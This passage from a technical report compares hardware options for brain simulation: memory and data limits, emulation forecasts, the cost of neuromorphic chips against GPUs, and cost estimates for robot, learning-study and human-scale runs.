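Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory capacity and the links between chips the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power, but they call the lack of data "more fundamental". On their report's website, they estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and a human brain 1 to 3 petabytes. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so it could hold a human-scale model, at least one without long-term plasticity, which the estimate leaves out.

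The roundworm *C. elegans* is good evidence for their view. It has about 300 neurons, while a computer chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Neuroscientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly four decades, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation. The diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, and the best recordings cover only about half the neurons for a few minutes.

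Larger brains need far more data. Sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times per second would produce 14 billion measurements per second. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons. Schons puts their sampling rate at 20 times per second, while Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about once per second. The recordings therefore produce 700 to 14,000 times fewer measurements per second than sampling the whole brain would.

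Collecting data also costs more than computing. Schons thinks a wiring map of a whole mouse brain would now take about five years and $100 million, while the simplest mouse model would need about 20 GPUs. Renting those would cost about $350,000 a year at $2 per GPU-hour, the price used in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a LessWrong post with technical appendices written mostly by the AI model Claude.

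However, simulating more detailed neurons takes much more hardware. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used 145,728 nodes. The argument about data applies mainly to emulating real brains. A researcher who tests a theory of learning on a randomly wired network doesn't need a wiring map, and may be limited mainly by the speed of the machine.

### When mammalian brains could be simulated

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025) estimates that cell-level simulations of a whole mouse brain will be possible around 2034 and of a marmoset brain around 2044, with the human brain probably later. The projections extend trends in supercomputers, cell classification, wiring maps and recordings of brain activity, and they depend on computer performance continuing to grow exponentially.

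Two teams have already run networks with 86 billion neurons, so hardware is ahead of these dates in neuron count. The dates seem to depend on biological detail and data as well as computer size. After the Fugaku run, in which Igarashi took part, GeekWire quoted the project as saying that biologically realistic simulations would need "much more experimental data production and model building work".

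An earlier forecast by Igarashi's group had a similar weakness. In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* described a run of 6 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, more than a third of the number in the human cortex. It predicted that supercomputers of the 2020s, about 100 times as powerful as K, would run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. Simulations have since reached the whole brain's number of neurons, but with mostly random wiring.

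Neuroscientists expect emulation to take much longer. In the survey *What are memories made of?* (2025), the median respondent gave even odds of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. The worm has only 300 neurons, so a lack of computing power can't explain the 20-year wait for its emulation.

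AI could bring these dates forward by speeding up the analysis of brain data. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to emulate a human brain. Much of that time would go to preparing and imaging tissue and testing the method on mice.

### Cost, flexibility and supply

GPU buyers share the cost of designing the chip with the whole AI industry, while the users or funders of a dedicated chip cover it alone. Suppose a dedicated chip costs $50 million to design and saves $1 for every GPU-hour it replaces. It would have to replace 50 million GPU-hours, or about 5,700 GPUs running for a year, to recover that cost. Few neuroscience groups need that much computing. FPGAs avoid most of the design cost because researchers can buy finished boards, as the neuroAIx group did.

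Dedicated chips also take a long time to develop. SpiNNaker2 took 12 years to go from the start of work to a large machine. The table shows how much mainstream hardware would grow over a project of that length, at the rates Zanichelli and colleagues give.

| Property | Growth every two years | Growth over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3 times | 729 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 17 times |
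| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 7.5 times |

At these rates, a chip designed to be 20 times better than its competitors at arithmetic would be far behind by the time it was ready, while one designed with 20 times their bandwidth between chips would still have almost three times as much. Dedicated designs should therefore concentrate on moving data.

A buyer should also expect the neuron model to change, because there is too little data to know how much biological detail a faithful simulation needs, and better data may show that today's models are wrong. This is a reason to prefer CPUs, GPUs, IPUs and SpiNNaker, which only need a new program, over FPGAs and analog circuits.

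Buyers who need plasticity should test it separately. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that long-term plasticity would raise the memory per synapse from 16 to 32 bytes and increase the computation by 1.5 to 3 times. The extra memory is a bigger problem for chips that store all their synapses in on-chip memory.

Neuromorphic hardware projects can stall or end, leaving users without newer hardware. According to IEEE Spectrum, IBM's TrueNorth had more than 130 users at over 40 institutions, but IBM's later NorthPole is a machine-learning chip, so those users had no newer IBM spiking chip to move to. Intel has listed no successor to Loihi 2, and by 2024 the BrainScaleS group had not carried out its plan to run the full microcircuit model on linked wafers.

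The IPU carries the same risk, while GeNN users can choose between GPUs from two makers. Describing a network in PyNN, a language that both NEST and BrainScaleS support, also makes it easier to move the network to another system if a machine is no longer available.

### Where AI chips are heading

The arithmetic in AI chips is becoming less suited to brain simulation. Much of the chips' peak speed comes from tensor cores, which multiply dense matrices at low precision. Spike delivery can't use them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the usable speed of an H100 at 67 trillion operations per second, about a fifteenth of its tensor-core peak. Low precision itself does little harm and saves memory. Simulations on IPUs passed the accuracy checks with 16-bit weights.

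Memory is growing more slowly than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues find that from Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 to El Capitan, computing power grew 42,400-fold while memory grew only 540-fold. Chips are gaining more on-chip memory, but this mainly helps small networks.

The LessWrong post estimates that emulating a human brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s to provide enough memory. Memory bandwidth could matter as much. At the post's estimate of about 11 petabytes of memory traffic per second, the emulation would need 36,000 H100s if scattered accesses reached 10% of peak bandwidth.

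Faster links help large networks more than small ones. AI systems need bandwidth for large transfers, but extra bandwidth does little to shorten the delay of a small message.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, another advantage of neuromorphic chips is that they process synapses only when spikes arrive, which can reduce computation by orders of magnitude. They say most GPU software doesn't do this, but GeNN and NEST GPU do. Results from these two simulators therefore already include the saving, so a neuromorphic chip needs a different advantage over them.

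### A robot, a learning study and a human-scale run

A robot in a closed loop needs hardware that finishes every simulation step on time and uses little power. A SpiNNaker2 chip does both, and researchers can still change the neuron model. BrainScaleS-2 normally runs 1,000 times faster than real time, which is too fast for a robot. Before choosing a neuromorphic chip, the designer should try a low-power GPU module such as the 15-watt Jetson, which has better software and a more secure supply. SpiNNaker2 is the better choice if the Jetson misses deadlines or drains the battery too quickly.

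Speed matters much more for a study of learning. The table shows how long it would take to simulate six months of model time in the microcircuit model with fixed weights.

| Machine | Time needed |
|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 6 months |
| GeNN on an RTX 4090 | 49 days |
| neuroAIx | 9 days |
| Four IPUs | 8 days |

Adding plasticity could change the ranking. If it doubled the memory per synapse, the model would no longer fit on four IPUs, and a run on eight would take about 12 days even without the extra computation. neuroAIx has unused external memory but does not yet support plasticity. GeNN does, but if plasticity tripled the computation, the run could take about five months.

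A group that is still changing its learning rule should therefore start with GPUs and run different versions on separate cards. Rewriting the program for IPUs or FPGAs makes sense once the rule is settled and the study needs many long runs. If a few hundred neurons are enough, one BrainScaleS-2 chip could simulate the six months, including learning, in under five hours.

A single human-scale run needs an enormous amount of memory for a short time, so it is best to rent GPUs or use an existing supercomputer, as the Digital Brain and *CerebroSim* did.

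*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that 20,000 H100s could run a human emulation at up to five times real time. This estimate is very optimistic. It assumes that each GPU runs at its full arithmetic speed and so can update 4.3 million five-compartment neurons in 11 microseconds. In the Digital Brain, each GPU held about 6 million simpler neurons and took 65 milliseconds per step.

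At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. If they ran at the Digital Brain's best speed, ten seconds of brain activity would take 11 minutes to simulate and cost about $7,000, not counting setup. An hour of activity would take almost three days and cost $2.6 million, which is still far less than it would cost to design a chip and build a dedicated machine for one run.
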